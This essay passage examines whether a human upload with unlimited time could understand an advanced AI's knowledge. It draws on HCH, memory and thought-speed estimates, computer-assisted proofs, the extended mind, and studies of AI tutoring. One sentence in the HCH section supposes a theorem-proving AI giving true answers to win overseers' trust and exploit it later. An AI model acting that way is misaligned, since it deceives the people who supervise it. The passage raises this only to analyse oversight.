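This is strong evidence that splitting works for following a rule, but it is no evidence about understanding it, because no request required the model to know why the rule solves the puzzle. The reason is short enough for a person to hold in mind. You can move 20 discs by moving the top 19 out of the way, moving the largest disc, and then moving the 19 back on top of it. The same method works for moving the 19, and so on down to a single disc.

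It also explains the number of moves, since each extra disc doubles the total and adds one. Anyone who sees this understands the solution without looking at any of the million moves. The explanation is obvious when the task is divided into one large disc and a smaller copy of the same puzzle, but dividing it into equal small steps doesn't reveal it. So how someone splits a problem matters a great deal, and choosing a good way to split it often requires some understanding already.

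### Ramanujan's flashes of insight

Some thinking does not seem to come in steps. In a 2019 forum post, *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu asked whether people who split every question into explicit sub-questions could match Srinivasa Ramanujan, an Indian mathematician who credited his family goddess with his insights. Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results, and other mathematicians have since proved almost all of them.

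In a well-known story, a friend read Ramanujan a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to *n*. The house numbers to the left of house *x* add up to the same total as those to its right. If *n* is between 50 and 500, what are *n* and *x*? Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction and so on, which gave the answer for streets of every length. He said he knew as soon as he heard the problem that the answer was a continued fraction, and when he asked himself which one, it came to mind.

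Zhu agreed that explicit steps are enough to check Ramanujan's results. He doubted that the steps could reproduce the intuitions that led to the results, since as far as he knew no later mathematician had thought in the same style.

Another reader thought the story exaggerated the mystery, and they showed how an experienced mathematician could reach the answer. The house numbers on the left add up to *x*(*x* − 1)/2, and those on the right to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 − *x*(*x* + 1)/2. Setting these equal gives *x*² = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Substituting *y* = 2*n* + 1 and *z* = 2*x* turns this into *y*² − 2*z*² = 1.

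Equations of this form are called Pell equations, and mathematicians have long known that continued fractions solve them. This one uses the continued fraction for the square root of 2, which is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). Stopping it at later points gives closer approximations, and every second one solves the equation, with *y* as the numerator and *z* as the denominator. These are 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. For 577/408, *n* is 288 and *x* is 204, and the house numbers on each side add up to 20,706.

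The reader thought an expert could see the connection to Pell's equation within a minute and would then think of continued fractions almost at once. Ramanujan had worked on continued fractions for years. Bruce Berndt, who proved the 3,542 theorems in the notebooks Ramanujan kept before he went to Cambridge, was convinced that Ramanujan had worked out every step and that nothing simply "came to" him. Ramanujan had even written down, before he made his famous remark about it, that 1,729 is the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways.

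People can have an insight without knowing its source. Sotala retells a case in which a firefighter ordered his crew out of a burning house just before the floor collapsed. He attributed the decision to extrasensory perception. In a later interview he was able to say what had bothered him: water had not affected the fire as it should have, the room was too hot for a kitchen fire, and it was strangely quiet. The fire was in a basement he did not know about, and the floor had muffled the noise.

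These cases make it plausible that explicit steps could explain many flashes of insight afterwards, but they do not show that the steps could replace the experience that produced those insights. The firefighter noticed that something was wrong because he had been in many fires, and someone working from a list of warning signs might have been too slow. But the upload only has to understand an AI's insight, which is easier than having it first, and has unlimited time to practise.

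In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Zhu discussed an AI that proves theorems the way Ramanujan did. A commenter guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the AI, studying the program until HCH knew how and why it worked, and then reason in the same way. This might require new theories, for example about how confident a reasoner should be in unproved mathematical statements.

The commenter was less sure how many steps this would take. Christiano had assumed that if HCH could simulate a computation with a budget of *N* steps, it could know everything the computation knew with a budget of *kN*, where *k* is a fairly small constant. If *k* is 10, a computation that takes 100 steps to simulate would need a budget of 1,000. The commenter pointed out that untangling an obscure program might take far more steps, perhaps a number that grows faster than any fixed power of *N*. If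 the required budget doubled with each added step, the same computation would need about 10³⁰ steps.

That would be a serious problem for Christiano's plan, because people need to supervise AI systems while the systems are running. It would not stop an upload with unlimited subjective time from eventually matching the AI, because even 10³⁰ steps is finite. The objection would apply to the upload only if reverse-engineering the program were sometimes impossible even with unlimited time and computation, which the commenter did not claim.

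Another reply, from a later discussion of Zhu's question, is that HCH can rely on an intuition simply because it works. If thousands of a theorem-prover's claims have turned out to be true, the people in HCH have good reason to believe the next one. They need to look further when the same intuition supports claims they cannot check, or when the program might be giving true answers to win their trust and exploit it later.

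This may be enough for epistemic dominance, depending on how one defines it, because HCH would know that the theorems are true. It is not enough for the upload, who also has to understand why they are true. Mathematicians who trusted Ramanujan's unproved results because his other results had been correct would have been right nearly every time, but they would still have needed the proofs, or something better, to understand why.

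## What would unlimited time give a single mind?

With unlimited time, an upload can eventually learn each thing an AI system learns without ever catching up, as with the AI that masters a theory every year while the upload needs two years for each. The difference in pace could be much larger. If an AI system learns 1,000 things a year and an upload learns the same things in the same order at 10 a year, the upload is 99,000 things behind after a century.

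The upload can catch up only if the AI slows down or the upload learns faster. If the AI stops learning after a century, the upload finishes the AI's list in year 10,000. The upload can also catch up if the AI keeps learning but slows down enough. Suppose the AI learns 1,000 things in its first year and another 1,000 each time its age doubles. After 1,024 years, the AI knows 11,000 things and the upload knows 10,240. The upload catches up about 90 years later.

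An upload running more than 100 times faster would also catch up, unless someone moved the AI to faster hardware too. To get ahead, the upload would also have to discover things the AI did not know.

Even if the AI's knowledge doubled every year, the upload would eventually learn each thing the AI knew. An AI that started with 1,000 things would know about a billion after 20 years, and an upload that learned ten things a year would need about 100 million years to learn them all. But this assumes that the upload forgets nothing and never learns more slowly than at the start, and there are reasons to doubt both.

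### How much a brain keeps

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer used several methods to estimate how much a normal adult remembers, and his estimates came to around a billion bits. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely possibilities, and ten bits are enough for 1,024.

*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes one method, which treats memory as a telephone line from the past to the future. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. Many tests offered a choice of answers, so even a vague memory counted. To allow for guessing, researchers often compared the scores with those of people who had never seen the material. Landauer divided the amount people remembered by the time they had spent on the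 material, and got close to 2 bits a second for every kind. Over a lifetime, this adds up to a few hundred megabytes.

Merkle considers the estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten and notes that it omits skills such as riding a bicycle. The estimate also drew a published critique, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988). Landauer titled his reply *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). That distinction matters for the upload because a person who has picked up a billion bits in 70 years may have room for far more.

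Researchers usually estimate the brain's storage capacity by counting synapses. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) multiply about 10¹⁴ synapses by 5 bits each to get 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, or some 60 terabytes (they round it to 50). An upload who never slept would take about 8 million years to fill this at Landauer's rate of 2 bits a second. Zheng and Meister call this capacity estimate far too high, because it assumes that every possible combination of synapse strengths would make a working brain. Merkle adds that the brain is highly redundant, so many synapses may contribute nothing to its capacity.

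Lasting memories may not be stored in synapses. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate* (Cook, 2026) lists evidence against the usual view that they are. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory, most of the tiny spines that carry synapses are replaced every two weeks, yet memories can last much longer. Fruit fly larvae that have learned to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook suggests that the machinery in the cell nucleus that maintains a cell's type also stores memories. He presents this as speculation, but his evidence is a good reason not to treat the synapse count as a measurement of capacity.

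An upload might have trouble using their memory long before it was full. Landauer speculated that people can recall facts flexibly and creatively because the brain has much more hardware than it needs to store them. If he was right, an upload might keep every fact but get worse at bringing the right ones together as they used up the spare capacity.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister also estimate that people perceive, think and act at only about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. As Meister explained to The Transmitter, the typist could produce any of about 1,000 strings of letters in the next second, and it takes about 10 bits to pick one of them.

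Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* reports that Zheng did not believe the figure at first, so she looked through about a century of published studies and found that it held up. The world record holder memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. A champion who inspects a Rubik's Cube and then solves it blindfolded takes in about 12 bits a second. Reading is faster, at 28 to 45 bits a second.

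Some larger figures come from counting differently. *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) puts reading at about 190 bits a second because it allows eight bits for every character. At one bit per character, the same reading speed gives about 24. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the subject, calculates that just describing the posture of 14 groups of joints takes about 465 bits a second. Zheng and Meister would not count most of that, because their rate includes only differences that change the outcome of the task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains. For typing, that means counting which key someone presses but not how hard, since pressing harder doesn't change the text.

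Deutsch has a different objection. When an interviewer for TNO's *David Deutsch on the development and application of AI* (2022) suggested that people process 50 bits a second, Deutsch said the true rate was probably higher because brain processes run partly in parallel. Zheng and Meister agree that the senses work in parallel but think central thought proceeds one step at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another, though considering them all at once would be a great advantage. The dispute continues in a 2025 reply by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, which Cook cites.

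The exact rate matters little to an upload with unlimited time, since a rate ten times higher only shortens the wait. Suppose the upload reads an AI model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in 16 bits. Reading all 16 trillion bits once, at 10 bits a second, would take about 50,000 years without a break. Memorising them at 2 bits a second would take about 250,000 years and use about 3 per cent of the memory capacity that Zheng and Meister calculate from synapses.

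The upload would then know a trillion numbers but might have no idea what any of them did. A 400-page book explaining what the model had discovered would contain about 800,000 characters. At one bit per character, the upload could read it in about 22 hours, although understanding it might take years. A mathematician can spend a month on one line of a proof, so the bit rate gives only a minimum time for learning something.

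### Why a mind of fixed size must repeat itself

A machine whose whole memory is three on/off switches has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states. Within eight steps, it must return to an earlier state. Because each state always leads to the same next state, the machine then repeats the same loop forever. Random events or outside signals could break the loop, but the machine would still have only those eight states.

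A brain has far more states, but still a finite number. If its synapses hold 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, the number of possible states has about 150 trillion digits. No real brain will run long enough to go through them all, but an upload who lived for ever with nowhere to write anything down would eventually run out of new thoughts.

A memory of fixed size would limit the upload to a finite number of separate ideas, but not to a finite number of facts, since one idea can cover infinitely many cases. The square of dots, for example, covers every sum of consecutive odd numbers starting from 1. More time would not raise the limit on ideas, and any AI with a memory of fixed size would have a limit of this kind too.

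External memory lets a mind escape the loop. Suppose the machine with three switches has an endless notepad and adds a stroke every time all its switches are off. The switches still go through the same states, but the number of strokes keeps growing, so the machine and notepad together never return to an earlier state. If an upload had an idea again after forgetting it, they could find it in their notes, see that it had failed and try something else.

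In reality, external memory has limits too. *Computational capacity of the universe* calculates that the universe's matter can hold about 10⁹⁰ bits, or about 10¹²⁰ if gravity is included. An AI would face the same limit. The thought experiment ignores it by giving the upload unlimited memory.

Notes do not make the upload's brain larger. If understanding a theory means having it in mind, the upload can understand only a finite number of separate theories at once. However fast it ran, the upload could never catch up with an AI whose memory kept growing and that forgot nothing. The upload could still understand the AI's theories one at a time by rereading its notes whenever it forgot something.

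An upload could never understand everything an AI system does if a single theory were too large to fit in the upload's brain. On the synapse estimate, such a theory would fill more than 600 million books of 400 pages each, even in its shortest form. If the brain's true capacity is a thousand times smaller, the theory would still fill more than 600,000 books. Working memory will probably be a problem much sooner, because people can relate only a few items in it at once.

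### Do old minds become inflexible?

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a future economy run by emulated people, whom he calls ems. He argues that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, become inflexible as they adapt through experience to particular environments. He expects most working ems to be 50 or older in subjective time, near their most productive age. But within a few subjective centuries, he thinks, they would no longer be able to compete with younger ems and would have to retire.

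Old software often has a similar problem. Programmers keep adapting a program to new needs, and each change relies on earlier ones, until nobody can alter one part without breaking several others. A mind that had spent 300 years on one theory of physics might have so many habits built on it that a beginner would learn a rival theory faster.

Hanson's comparison is suggestive, but nobody has observed a 300-year-old mind. Old people often find it harder to learn new things, but their brain tissue has aged too, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from experience.

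An em can also learn too slowly to compete and still keep learning. One who needs eleven months to learn what a younger em learns in ten might lose their job in Hanson's competitive economy, but an upload with no deadline can take the extra month. Hanson's argument therefore supports only the claim that progress slows. To show a hard plateau, he would need evidence that flexibility eventually falls to zero, or falls so fast that the gains add up to a finite total.

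### Starting again from an earlier copy

An upload who had become inflexible could return to an earlier copy of themselves. Hanson thinks uploads could afford to save a copy at least every five subjective minutes. An upload who had become inflexible at 300 could start again from a copy made at 30, but the restored copy would remember nothing from the 270 years since and would have to relearn it all from the older one's notes.

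Suppose that each copy stays flexible for 270 years, learns one unit of new material a year and relearns old material three times as fast. The original learns 270 units. The next copy spends 90 years relearning those and has 180 years left for new material, reaching 450. The one after that spends 150 years relearning and reaches 570, and the next reaches 650. No copy will get past 810 units, because relearning that much would take all 270 years. Resets might therefore restore the upload's flexibility and still leave a fixed limit on how much it can know.

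The upload can raise this ceiling by finding better ways to teach the old material. Students now learn calculus in a year, though it took mathematicians generations to work out. If each copy could shorten the course enough, there might be no ceiling. The upload could also have different copies learn different subjects, but someone would still have to combine what they learned.

Instead of resetting, the upload could start a fresh young copy, teach it, and retire. In Hanson's future, retired ems can live very cheaply by running slowly. This way nobody loses any memories. But if the young copy goes on to understand the AI's next theory, the retired one still does not understand it.

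This matters only if we are asking whether one continuing person could understand everything, because then we have to decide whether the young copy is that person. If we are asking what a human mind is capable of, any copy's success answers the question. Hanson thinks ems would see the end of a copy made for a short task as a part of themselves they chose not to remember, rather than as a death. But losing 270 years would be harder to accept than losing an afternoon. He also says it is unclear whether identity fades gradually or breaks suddenly as copies diverge.

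### What "healthy" and "motivated" rule out

The upload is healthy by assumption, which excludes dementia, damaged tissue and the gradual failure of the emulation. If old people learn slowly only because their neurons have aged, the upload will not have this problem. But if experience itself makes minds rigid, a healthy brain will become rigid too, just as a healthy adult finds it hard to lose a foreign accent. The upload would also still forget things, because forgetting is a normal part of healthy memory.

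The fairer definition of "healthy" is free of disease and damage, and under that definition Hanson's objection still applies. Defining it to mean that the upload never becomes less able to learn would remove the objection, but it would also assume part of what the thought experiment is meant to find out. Engineers might have to keep altering the upload's brain to preserve its ability to learn, and at some point that would be an enhancement.

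Motivation raises a similar problem, because nobody knows whether a human being could want to study for 50,000 years. The thought experiment assumes that the upload does, so boredom and despair do not count as limits on understanding. But a motivated person may still defend a mistaken theory for centuries because they care about it so much.

### What thinking alone cannot supply

Even a mind that stayed flexible forever would need more than time. In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern considers a room from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z* where a year passes for every day outside. Nobody inside can leave, send a message or receive supplies until the door opens again. Gwern argues that the room would be surprisingly useless for most research.

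Researchers in the room could read papers about rats, but they would have trouble getting live rats for experiments. They could not run a drug trial on patients outside. Even combining the results of published studies would be hard, because papers often leave out numbers needed for the analysis, and nobody in the room could email to ask for them. Pure mathematicians would do better, since they need less from outside, but Gwern doubts that a year's head start would often be worth it.

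Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took. Suppose a new drug takes five years to design and five to test on patients. If the designers worked fast enough to finish in five days, the drug would still take just over five years. Making them another million times faster would save less than five more days.

An upload is better off than somebody locked in the room. Gwern points out that an upload can use the internet, relies on power stations and factories that other people run, and does not age. A person who earned a dozen doctorates in the room would spend much of their life there. An upload running 365 times faster than a person would wait 1,825 subjective years for a five-year drug trial. The upload could work on something else in the meantime, or slow down so that the wait felt like five years.

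Waiting for data therefore delays the upload but does not limit what they can understand, unless the data never arrives. Suppose two theories of gravity agree on every measurement anyone has made and differ only at distances no instrument can reach. An upload could understand both perfectly and think about them for a million years without finding out which was true, and an AI with the same measurements would not know either.

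If the AI does have the missing measurements, it can pass them on, though there may be too many to read. A petabyte of raw data (8 × 10¹⁵ bits) would take about 25 million years to read at 10 bits a second. The upload would normally read a summary and check parts of the data at random. That may be enough to understand the result, because a few well-chosen measurements can show why a theory is right. This approach would not help much if the theory depended on a faint pattern spread over the whole petabyte.

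Other people may be harder to replace. Gwern describes research as partly a social process, in which explaining and defending an idea to others exposes mistakes. Someone who works alone can easily spend a year on an approach that leads nowhere, or reinvent something that is standard in another field. Even a group can convince itself of something false or lack the right expertise. The novelist Neal Stephenson imagined scholars who shut themselves away for a thousand years at a time, and Gwern thinks a real group of academics who did this would almost certainly waste their talents.

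Gwern offers no measurements for this, but the reasoning is plausible because people tend to judge their own arguments less well than other people's. Unlimited time does not fix this, because the upload might spend a thousand years building on a mistake instead of noticing it. Copies of the upload would miss many of the same mistakes, so other people would be better critics, and the AI might be better still. But if the upload could not see a mistake even after the AI pointed it out, they would have to take the AI's word for it.

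## When do tools extend a person's understanding, and when do they replace it?

The thought experiment lets the upload use any tools they want, but tools differ in how much thinking they do for the user. A notebook does almost none, while an AI assistant can do all of it. From least to most, the main kinds of tool are storage, notation, calculation, search and proof checking, AI assistants, and changes to the emulated brain itself. As the upload is allowed more of these, they can produce the AI's answers more easily, and we learn less about the upload from those answers.

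### Paper, symbols and calculators

Most people can't multiply 347 by 86 in their heads, because they forget one part of the calculation while working out the other. On paper, they can write down 6 × 347 = 2,082 and 80 × 347 = 27,760, and add them to get 29,842. The paper only stores the numbers, while the person does every step and can explain why the method works. They therefore understand the answer as well as someone who did it all mentally.

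Notation can improve a person's understanding. Suppose someone asks you to think of a number, double it, add 6, halve the result and take away the number you started with. The answer is always 3, and you could try a hundred numbers without seeing why. In algebra, the instructions become (2*n* + 6)/2 − *n*, which is *n* + 3 − *n*. From this you can see why the starting number makes no difference, and that adding 10 instead of 6 would always give 5. You would still understand this without the written algebra in front of you.

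When a computer does a calculation, what a person understands of the result depends on what they already know. Computers have shown that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1, a number with about 7.2 million digits, is prime. *Some Thoughts and a Proposal in the Philosophy of Mathematics* uses this example and points out that a twelve-year-old can grasp the claim with no idea how anyone proved it.

A standard test for numbers of this form starts with 4. The computer squares it, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after dividing by the number being tested. It then repeats these steps on each new remainder. If the number is 2*ᵖ* − 1, where *p* is an odd prime, it is prime exactly when the result after *p* − 2 rounds is 0. For 2⁵ − 1, which is 31, the three rounds give 14, 8 and 0, so 31 is prime. The larger number takes about 24 million rounds.

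A mathematician who has proved that the test works understands why a final 0 means the number is prime, even if a computer did all 24 million rounds, while the twelve-year-old has to take this on trust. They have the same computer and answer, but only the mathematician could say what would follow if the last remainder were 1.

### Otto's notebook

Some philosophers think that a tool can become part of its user's mind. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) use the example of Tetris, a computer game where players turn falling shapes to fit the gaps below. Players take about a second to turn a shape 90 degrees in their heads, but only about 0.3 seconds to choose the button and turn it on the screen, and they often do the latter to find out whether the shape fits. If a brain implant turned the shape, we would call that thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to call it something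 else when the same process happens on a screen.

Clark and Chalmers make a similar argument about beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, so they conclude that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook. The philosopher Brie Gertler considers this argument more contentious than the one about processes such as turning a shape.

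Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he consults it whenever it is relevant, can get at the information easily, and trusts what he finds without checking it. He also wrote each entry because he had accepted it at the time, although they are unsure whether a belief requires past acceptance. They think the internet would fail several of these conditions for most people.

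Some object that a thief could take Otto's notebook, or that he cannot read it in the dark. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga's memory can fail too, if she is drunk or asleep, or if a surgeon damages it. Otto also has to look at the page, whereas Inga simply remembers. They argue that this makes no deep difference, because the robot in the film *The Terminator* sees its memories displayed in front of its eyes but still has them as memories.

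Other philosophers object that marks on paper have meaning only because people give it to them, while thoughts have meaning without anyone interpreting them. Adams and Aizawa, in *Andy Clark on intrinsic content and extended cognition*, accept that a mind could in principle extend outside the head. Many standard theories of mind allow this, because on those theories what matters is how a mind works, not what it is made of. The more radical claim is that ordinary people's minds already extend outside their heads.

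Even if Clark and Chalmers are right about Otto, their conditions for belief are too weak for understanding. If Otto reads in a reliable book that 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is prime and writes it in his notebook, then by their standard he believes it. He could also copy out a full proof, find any line of it easily and trust every line, yet be unable to answer a single what-if question about it. A notebook can store a fact until Otto needs it, but to understand an explanation he has to be able to do something new with it.

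Clark later described a more demanding condition, that the brain has to know what information is stored outside it, how far to trust that information, how to retrieve it and how to combine it with what the person already knows. Knowing how to combine the two comes close to understanding.

### Unlimited understanding through tools

In a recent book chapter, Clark argues that there may be no limit to what people who use tools can understand. A cat can never be taught to appreciate quantum theory, because it has to rely on the brain it was born with. People build calculators, computers and now generative AI, and use them to build further tools. Clark thinks this turns people into a succession of different thinking systems, none bound by the limits of human biology.

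Boudry and colleagues support this by arguing that the ways of extending a mind are open-ended because people can combine them. A biologist might use a microscope to photograph cells, a program to count them, a graph to show how the count changes and a colleague to criticise the conclusion. Each new device can work with all the earlier ones, so showing that one tool does not help rules out very little.

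This is a good reason not to infer the limits of people from the limits of brains without tools. But Clark is thinking partly of future groups that include both people and AI systems. If such a group understands something, it may be because its AI members do, just as a hospital can treat a rare disease that most of its staff know nothing about. Clark's claim could be true of the group even if none of the people in it understood what the group understands.

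Clark considers a version of this worry, that people might gain more and more control over the world without a satisfying grasp of why their methods work, and defends his claim against it. The worry is more serious for the upload, who has to understand why things are true to match the AI. Mathematicians have argued about such a case since 1976.

### A proof that nobody can survey

Computers can search for proofs as well as check them. Aaronson's *Death of proof greatly exaggerated* mentions an example from 1996, when a program by William McCune settled the Robbins conjecture, a problem about the rules of logic that people had failed to solve for 60 years. The proof was half a page long, but it used substitutions so strange that nobody had thought of them. A person can check it in an afternoon and still wonder why anyone would try those steps.

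The other result concerns triples of whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, where 3² + 4² = 5². In 2016 Marijn Heule and his collaborators used a computer to show that you can colour every whole number up to 7,824 red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour, but not up to 7,825. The proof takes up 200 terabytes. At ten bits a second, the upload would need about 5 million years to read it, and might learn only that every colouring fails somewhere.

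The best-known computer proof shows that four colours are enough for any flat map if regions that share a border must have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this result, the four-colour theorem, in 1976 by assuming that some map needs five colours and looking at the smallest such map.

If this map contains a region with only three neighbours, we can shrink that region to nothing. The new map is smaller, so four colours are enough for it. When we put the region back, its neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one free, so the original map did not need five. Mathematicians call an arrangement reducible if an argument like this rules it out. To prove the theorem, they had to find a list of reducible arrangements and show that every map must contain at least one of them.

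Alfred Kempe thought in 1879 that four cases were enough to prove the four color theorem, but he had made a mistake. According to John D. Cook's *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, Appel and Haken used 1,834 arrangements, and a computer program checked each one. They acknowledge that nobody can check the proof without a computer.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument. Mathematicians find a traditional proof convincing, and they can formalize it and survey it, meaning they can check all of it themselves. Nobody can survey the four-colour proof, because checking the computer's calculations would take more than a lifetime. Mathematicians therefore rely on the computer having worked properly, much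 as physicists rely on their instruments. Tymoczko concluded that they know the theorem partly by experiment.

Several philosophers disagreed. According to Secco and Pereira, Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the act of checking it. A good mathematician's proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if a student cannot follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought that calculations always depend partly on experience, whether people or machines do them. Appel recalled an early talk about the proof at which listeners over 40 distrusted the computer, while those under 40 distrusted the 700 pages of hand calculations.

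These are strong replies on the question of trust. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, adds that mathematicians already trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and he sees little reason for them not to trust software. But a proof can be reliable without giving people an explanation.

Tymoczko's argument depends on the length of a human life, which does not limit the upload. An upload could check all 1,834 arrangements by hand, surveying every step, and would then know that the theorem is true without relying on any computer except the one they run on. But they might have learned very little about why four colours are enough. They could already have understood the general strategy from the region with three neighbours, and checking the arrangements might show only that each one is reducible.

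Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, thought that the controversy had little to do with doubt about the four-colour theorem. Mathematicians wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true. According to Cook, they still have no proof that shows a reader why four colours are always enough. Jackson and Richmond attempted a human-readable proof, but Noam Zeilberger found what he considered major errors in it.

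A newer computer proof suggests that people can come to understand more even as the machine does more. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) relies on a list of more than 8,000 arrangements. A program found where the list needed additions, and no human has to look at the list. But the paper also gives people something to study, because it aims to explain why the number of reducible arrangements in a map grows in proportion to the map's size, unless certain rings of regions prevent this.

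### Processes too long to inspect

Scientists face the same difficulty with computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they do not know everything in it that bears on whether to accept the result. It is essentially opaque to them if their nature makes knowing all of this impossible. He thinks most simulations are too fast and complex for any person or group, in practice, to reproduce or understand what happens inside them.

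Much of this opacity is only temporary for the upload, who can save every step of a simulation and study the record for as long as they like. A process would be essentially opaque to them if they had to remember all its relevant steps at once and there were more steps than their brain could store. That limit disappears if they may look the steps up in a notebook.

Humphreys would be wary of this reply. He thinks philosophers of science should pay attention to what people can do in practice, and calls it "a philosophical fantasy" to imagine a computer that calculates everything in no time. A weather forecast that takes a million years to compute is useless as a forecast. But he accepts arguments about what is possible in principle when they are meant to show that some knowledge is impossible. If an upload with unlimited time could not understand a simulation, no working scientist could, but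 working scientists would be no better off if the upload succeeded after 5 million years.

People can also understand the result of an opaque process. The economist Thomas Schelling moved counters of two colours around a board to study why cities become segregated. A counter moves to an empty square if, say, fewer than a third of its neighbours share its colour. After many moves, the colours end up in separate blocks, although the rule allows a counter to stay where its colour is in the minority. When a counter leaves, its old neighbours of the same colour have one fewer match, so some of them fall below the threshold and move as well.

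Humphreys notes that people ran the first versions of this model by hand, but nearly all later simulations need a computer. Someone who understands the small version can explain what happens with a million counters, even though they could never follow every move. They could also predict that the colours would stay more mixed if counters moved only when they had no neighbours of their own colour. An upload could likewise learn the reason for an AI's result from a smaller or simpler case, if one exists.

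### When the tool knows the answer

If the AI counts as one of the upload's tools, the upload can match the AI's output immediately by copying it. When somebody asks a what-if question, the upload can pass it to the AI and read out the reply. A ten-year-old with the same access could do equally well. Counting the AI as a tool would therefore make the answer to this report's question yes, but we would learn nothing about human minds.

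Calling the AI part of the upload's extended mind would not help, because the ten-year-old's mind would have been extended in the same way. In a fairer test, the AI would teach the upload with no time limit, and the upload would then answer new questions with the AI switched off. The upload could keep notebooks, symbols and a calculator, since people who understand a theory normally need these to apply it. The upload could not keep a store of ready-made answers to every possible question, because that would be the AI in another form.

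Experiments on people working with AI systems mostly measure how good the combined result is, rather than how much the person understands. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone. On average, though, it did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant difference.

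Malone told MIT Sloan that many people would have expected the combination of people and AI to be much better. Combining them did tend to help when people were better than the AI at a task, and when the task was to create something. Josh Clark's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (2024) describes a task to spot fake reviews in which the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, and letting less accurate people make the final decision lowered the score. To improve on the AI, they had to recognise its mistakes, but they overruled it too often when it was right.

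An upload would face this problem whenever they had to decide whether to believe an AI that knew more than they did. But the people in these experiments had little time to learn the task or how the AI behaved, and the AI systems date from 2023 or earlier. The results are therefore weak evidence of what someone could learn from an AI over centuries.

People have worked with machines for longer in chess. In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won an online tournament for human and machine teams, in a field that included grandmasters with their own computers. The amateurs were especially good at judging which program to trust in each position.

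Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner seems to add little or nothing in a game at normal speed. In correspondence chess, where players have days to think and the rules allow programs, nearly all top-level games end in draws. Even in 2005, a team's strength was a poor measure of how well its human members understood chess. The amateurs who won that year produced better moves than the grandmasters' teams did, but hardly anyone would say that they understood chess better than a grandmaster.

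The best evidence on learning comes from an experiment that gave pupils AI and then took it away. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, and its four 90-minute sessions covered about 15 per cent of the term's mathematics.

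The researchers randomly assigned the pupils to three groups. One group practised with only their textbook and notes. Another could also use GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third group used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. All the pupils then took a test without help.

During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48 per cent higher than the pupils with only books, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127 per cent higher. In the test, the GPT Base group scored 17 per cent lower than the pupils with only books, and the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as them. So the hints prevented most of the harm, but even the GPT Tutor group's large improvement in practice did not carry over to what pupils could do alone.

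Many pupils had asked GPT Base for solutions they could have tried to find themselves. An upload who wants to understand would have more reason to refuse the answers, and we can't infer from four lessons what a thousand years of good teaching would do. But the trial shows that people can work through a subject with an AI, get nearly everything right and still learn less than if they had worked alone. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, a paper from April 2026, seems to report a similar result, judging by its title.

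### Rebuilding the upload

The most powerful tool would change the upload's own brain. Bostrom's point about indirect reach suggests that an upload with unlimited time could study neuroscience and computing until they could design a mind that understood the AI. Building that mind as a separate program would only give them a second AI to understand. If they turned themselves into it, they might understand the first AI, but it is unclear whether that would count as a human understanding it.

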